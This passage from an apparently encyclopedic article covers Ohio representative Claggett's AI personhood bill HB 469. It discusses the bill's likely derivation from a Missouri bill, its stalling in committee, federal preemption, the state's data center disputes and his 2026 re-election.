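The unused definition is the best evidence that the texts are related. Both bills define "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that arise from an AI system's complex internal algorithms, and neither uses the term again. Strohacker pointed out the oversight in the Ohio bill. Two people drafting separately would be very unlikely to make the same oversight, though they could easily have had the same ideas about AI.

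The main difference in substance is the rule on parent companies. Missouri's version lets courts look past a subsidiary and hold its parent company responsible. Ohio's version is friendlier to business because it protects the parent unless the injured person overcomes that protection.

HB 469 almost certainly derives from the Missouri bill or from a source the two share, but the evidence does not show which. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a 2026 report on similar bills in twelve states, describes many near-verbatim passages and "ample evidence of coordination across state lines," but it does not trace the text of HB 469. The Regulatory Review reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied a list of eleven kinds of nonhuman entities from Utah's law. HB 469 has no such list, so it belongs to a different family of bills. Neither account names a model bill for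 HB 469 or the person who drafted it, and Claggett could have started from Missouri's published text.

Missouri legislators later revised their own version as *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, which a House committee approved 10 to 0. The revision kept the declaration that AI is nonsentient and the definition of "emergent properties." It dropped "owner" and "manufacturer" and defined "deployer" and "end-user" instead, which makes it easier to distinguish the company that builds an AI system from the one that deploys it.

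## The bill's standing, data centers and re-election, 2026

HB 469 has apparently not had a hearing since November 13, 2025, when TechNet and Scott criticized it. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists that hearing as the third and last. Claggett told Evans that month that amendments were coming, including a narrower definition of AI, but in August 2026 the House committee's record still showed three hearings, no amendment and no vote.

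The Ohio House of Representatives tracks each bill through nine stages, from introduction to the governor's desk. As of April 2026, HB 469 had completed two of them, introduction and assignment to a committee, according to the House. It still needed approval from a committee and the full House, and then the same in the Senate.

Very little time is left for that. Ohio carries unfinished bills over from the first year of a General Assembly to the second, but not from one General Assembly to the next. A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers when the 136th General Assembly ends at the turn of the year. A member who still wants it has to reintroduce it under a new number, and the hearings start over.

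Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported on November 9 that the state had no substantial AI regulations and that members of both parties were trying to pass some before their December deadline. Three days later, Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, counted eight AI bills still in Claggett's committee. HB 469 is probably one of them, since it had not left the committee by August.

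Republican leaders were hurrying that month to pass their priorities before a Democratic governor, Amy Acton, took office in January. Buchanan (2026), in *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end*, named abortion, guns, diversity programs in schools and data centers as the main issues, and did not mention AI personhood. Members could still attach the text of HB 469 to a bill closer to passing, as legislatures sometimes do in their last weeks, but nothing suggests that anyone plans to.

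### Why the bill stalled

Claggett schedules his committee's hearings, so he could have given his own bill a fourth, and he seemed to want one. Around the end of 2025, Dalmar TV's *Ohio Lawmakers Weigh AI Regulations as Trump Executive Order Limits State Authority* described a law declaring AI nonsentient as one of the committee's priorities for the new year.

In March 2026 the committee heard Ty Mathews's House Bill 628 three times in two weeks, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, so lack of time doesn't explain the delay very well. HB 628 would let the attorney general license private organizations to verify AI products. Companies could opt in and receive something like a "green check mark," as Mathews put it. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified for the bill, and so did the Alliance for Secure AI, which had supported HB 469 in November.

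The unfinished amendments are a more likely cause, because Claggett had little reason to ask the committee to vote on a text he intended to change. A good definition of AI is hard to write, but Missouri's legislators revised their version and got it through a committee. Claggett may also have lacked support among House leaders, who decide what reaches the floor. He does not appear to have given a reason publicly.

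HB 469 was one of several Ohio AI bills that stalled. In February, Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026) looked at a range of the state's AI bills and found that none was close to passage. All were still in their first committee, and none had received more than three hearings.

In a November 2025 interview republished by the Ohio House of Representatives, Claggett had said that his committee was reviewing about 15 AI measures and predicted that many would get out of committee because "there's a lot of good ones." Ford's count of eight a year later does not prove that the other seven advanced, because the two counts may be based on different definitions of an AI bill. Even if some did leave the committee, they had not led to any substantial regulation in Ohio by November 2026.

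### What he said about AI and Washington

In February 2026 Claggett again played down HB 469's marriage ban. He told the Statehouse News Bureau that the bill was more about stopping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions and creating ethical problems.

The bill only partly serves this purpose, because a bank could still use AI to reject loan applications and a law firm could still use it to decide which cases to take. To keep AI out of such decisions altogether, Claggett would need a different bill.

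He also took positions on other members' proposals. Dalmar TV reported that he thought AI systems giving health or wellness advice should meet ethical standards like those for human professionals. This is compatible with HB 469, since the duty would fall on the company behind the system. He supported a ban on deepfakes made without the subject's consent but wanted it to protect civil liberties. So he probably didn't oppose the idea behind the deepfake bill, House Bill 185, even though he wasn't among its early cosponsors.

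In November 2025 Republicans in Congress considered using the annual defense bill to block state AI laws, which complicated all of these bills. Claggett was one of 280 state legislators who signed a letter against the plan. In the interview on the Ohio House of Representatives site, he said he agreed with President Trump about "having one system for the nation on some of the stuff." He still opposed the plan because states had moved faster than Congress and he did not want Ohio to wait.

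Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that December. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, although the threat of lawsuits or lost federal money can discourage a legislature from passing one. State Affairs' *Lawmakers pitch study panel to guide state AI regulations* (2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as effectively prohibiting states from enforcing their own AI policies. Claggett said that his committee would not pause its work, and it went on to hold hearings in February and March.

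Federal action arguably threatened HB 469 less than it threatened most of the other bills. Marriage, property and company law are mainly state matters, and a federal AI law would not obviously need to touch them. The bill's liability rules were more exposed, because they would affect developers selling the same product in every state.

Claggett's committee was meanwhile considering a similar limit on Ohio's local governments. State Affairs reported that House Bill 392, sponsored by Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou, was meant to prevent a patchwork of local AI rules. Trump had made much the same argument about the states. Someone could consistently support the state bill and oppose the federal limits, for example by holding that states have a constitutional independence that cities lack. But Claggett's argument that government should act quickly against local harm is harder to confine to states.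 His view of House Bill 392 is not clear.

### The data center dispute

The legal status of AI was a minor issue in Ohio politics in 2026 compared with data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services. Ohio has about 200, the fifth most of any state, and most are in central Ohio, which includes Claggett's district. The state's consumer advocate estimated that a large data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes (Henry 2026, *Ohio lawmakers are creating bipartisan data center committee*). That spring a citizens' group was collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban new data centers above 25 megawatts.

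The House first responded with House Bill 646, introduced over the winter break, which would create a commission to study data centers. Claggett's committee held hearings on the bill, and the House passed it unanimously in March. It was still pending in a Senate committee in May.

By then the leaders of both chambers had opted for a joint committee instead. On May 13, Representative Adam Holmes and Senator Brian Chavez, who chair their chambers' energy committees, announced the Joint Data Center Committee, which they would co-chair. Chavez told Henry that the committee would be "a much faster process" than the commission but did not necessarily have to replace it. Senate President Rob McColley thought the commission was too broad to examine anything in depth.

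Speaker Huffman appointed Claggett to the joint committee, along with Republican Heidi Workman and Democrat Chris Glassburn. The other senators were Republicans Bill Reineke and Shane Wilkin and Democrat Willis Blackshear Jr., according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Holmes, Chavez Announce Joint Data Center Committee* (2026). Republicans held six of the eight seats.

Claggett was a natural choice because his committee had handled the House's own bill on the subject and his construction background was relevant to residents' worries about water and land. As an ordinary member of the new panel, he did not control its agenda. Neither the announcement of the panel nor Henry's article on its launch quotes him.

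The committee's job was to collect and publish information about the economic, environmental and security effects of data centers. Chavez called it a "fact-finding mission." The committee planned to hear from residents and from companies such as Google and Meta at meetings on May 27 and 28, and at least once a week after that.

Legislation came sooner than that plan suggested. Trau (2026), in *Ohio lawmakers unveil data center regulations*, reported a proposal on June 9, less than two weeks after the first scheduled meeting. On Chavez's timetable, the committee would have met about three times by then, so its hearings can't have influenced the proposal much. The attempt to send the rules to the governor failed late the next night, just before the summer recess. Donaldson (2026), in *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?*, attributed the failure to a dispute over a tax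 break.

The argument continued into the fall. Ohio exempts data centers from sales tax. A bipartisan Senate bill would end the exemption, but Buchanan cited a report that the bill faced "long odds for passage." A draft Republican proposal would make it easier for utilities to take private land for projects such as data centers. In November, the Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?* treated the outcome as an open question.

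The joint committee does not appear to have issued formal findings, and Buchanan's summary of the debate doesn't mention the committee. If the Senate does not act on House Bill 646, the proposal for the commission that Claggett's committee worked on will also die at the end of the year.

### Re-election

Claggett ran unopposed in the Republican primary on May 5, 2026, and received 8,676 votes. On November 3 he defeated Mason Blankenship to win a third term.

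Claggett's party, the Republicans, held 65 of the 99 House seats before the election and 53 or 54 after it. They lost three seats in recounts, as Kasler (2026) reported in *Election results headed for certification*. The undecided seat was District 44, where the Republican, Ed Schimmel, led by 56 votes with a recount still to come, according to Ohio Tri Cities' *Democrats net three Ohio House seats in recounts* (2026).

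Data centers and property taxes were prominent issues in that year's legislative races, and Claggett had a more visible connection to data centers than most members. But District 68 was a safe Republican seat. Trump had carried it by almost 20 points in 2024, and he had won none of the seats that Republicans lost or might still lose by more than 11. Claggett's victory is therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of his record on technology.

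### Prospects for 2027

Claggett's committee posts for the next General Assembly are not yet known. The new House elects its Speaker in January, and the Speaker appoints the chairs. Two Speakers have given Claggett a leading post on the technology committee, which suggests his position does not depend on one Speaker's support.

Claggett would have to introduce the personhood bill again. The three hearings already held would no longer count, but he could start with a narrower definition of AI and a clear line between owners and developers instead of amending the old text in committee.

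A new version would also face a House with fewer Republicans. Overriding a governor's veto takes three-fifths of each chamber, or 60 votes in the House. Republicans could do that alone in the 136th General Assembly, but in the 137th they will need at least six Democrats. This matters less for AI than for abortion or guns, because Ohio's AI bills often have sponsors from both parties. Christine Cockley, a Democrat who signed the same letter to Congress as Claggett, wrote the chatbot bill with Ty Mathews and a bill for an AI study commission with Fischer, both Republicans. All three won re-election.

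Acton's view of AI personhood is unknown, and a ban on it might not divide the parties. The liability rules are more likely to cause trouble, because TechNet opposed them and they could affect many Ohio businesses.

Ohio limits House members to four consecutive terms. Claggett's third term runs through 2028, and he could serve until the end of 2030 if he won another.
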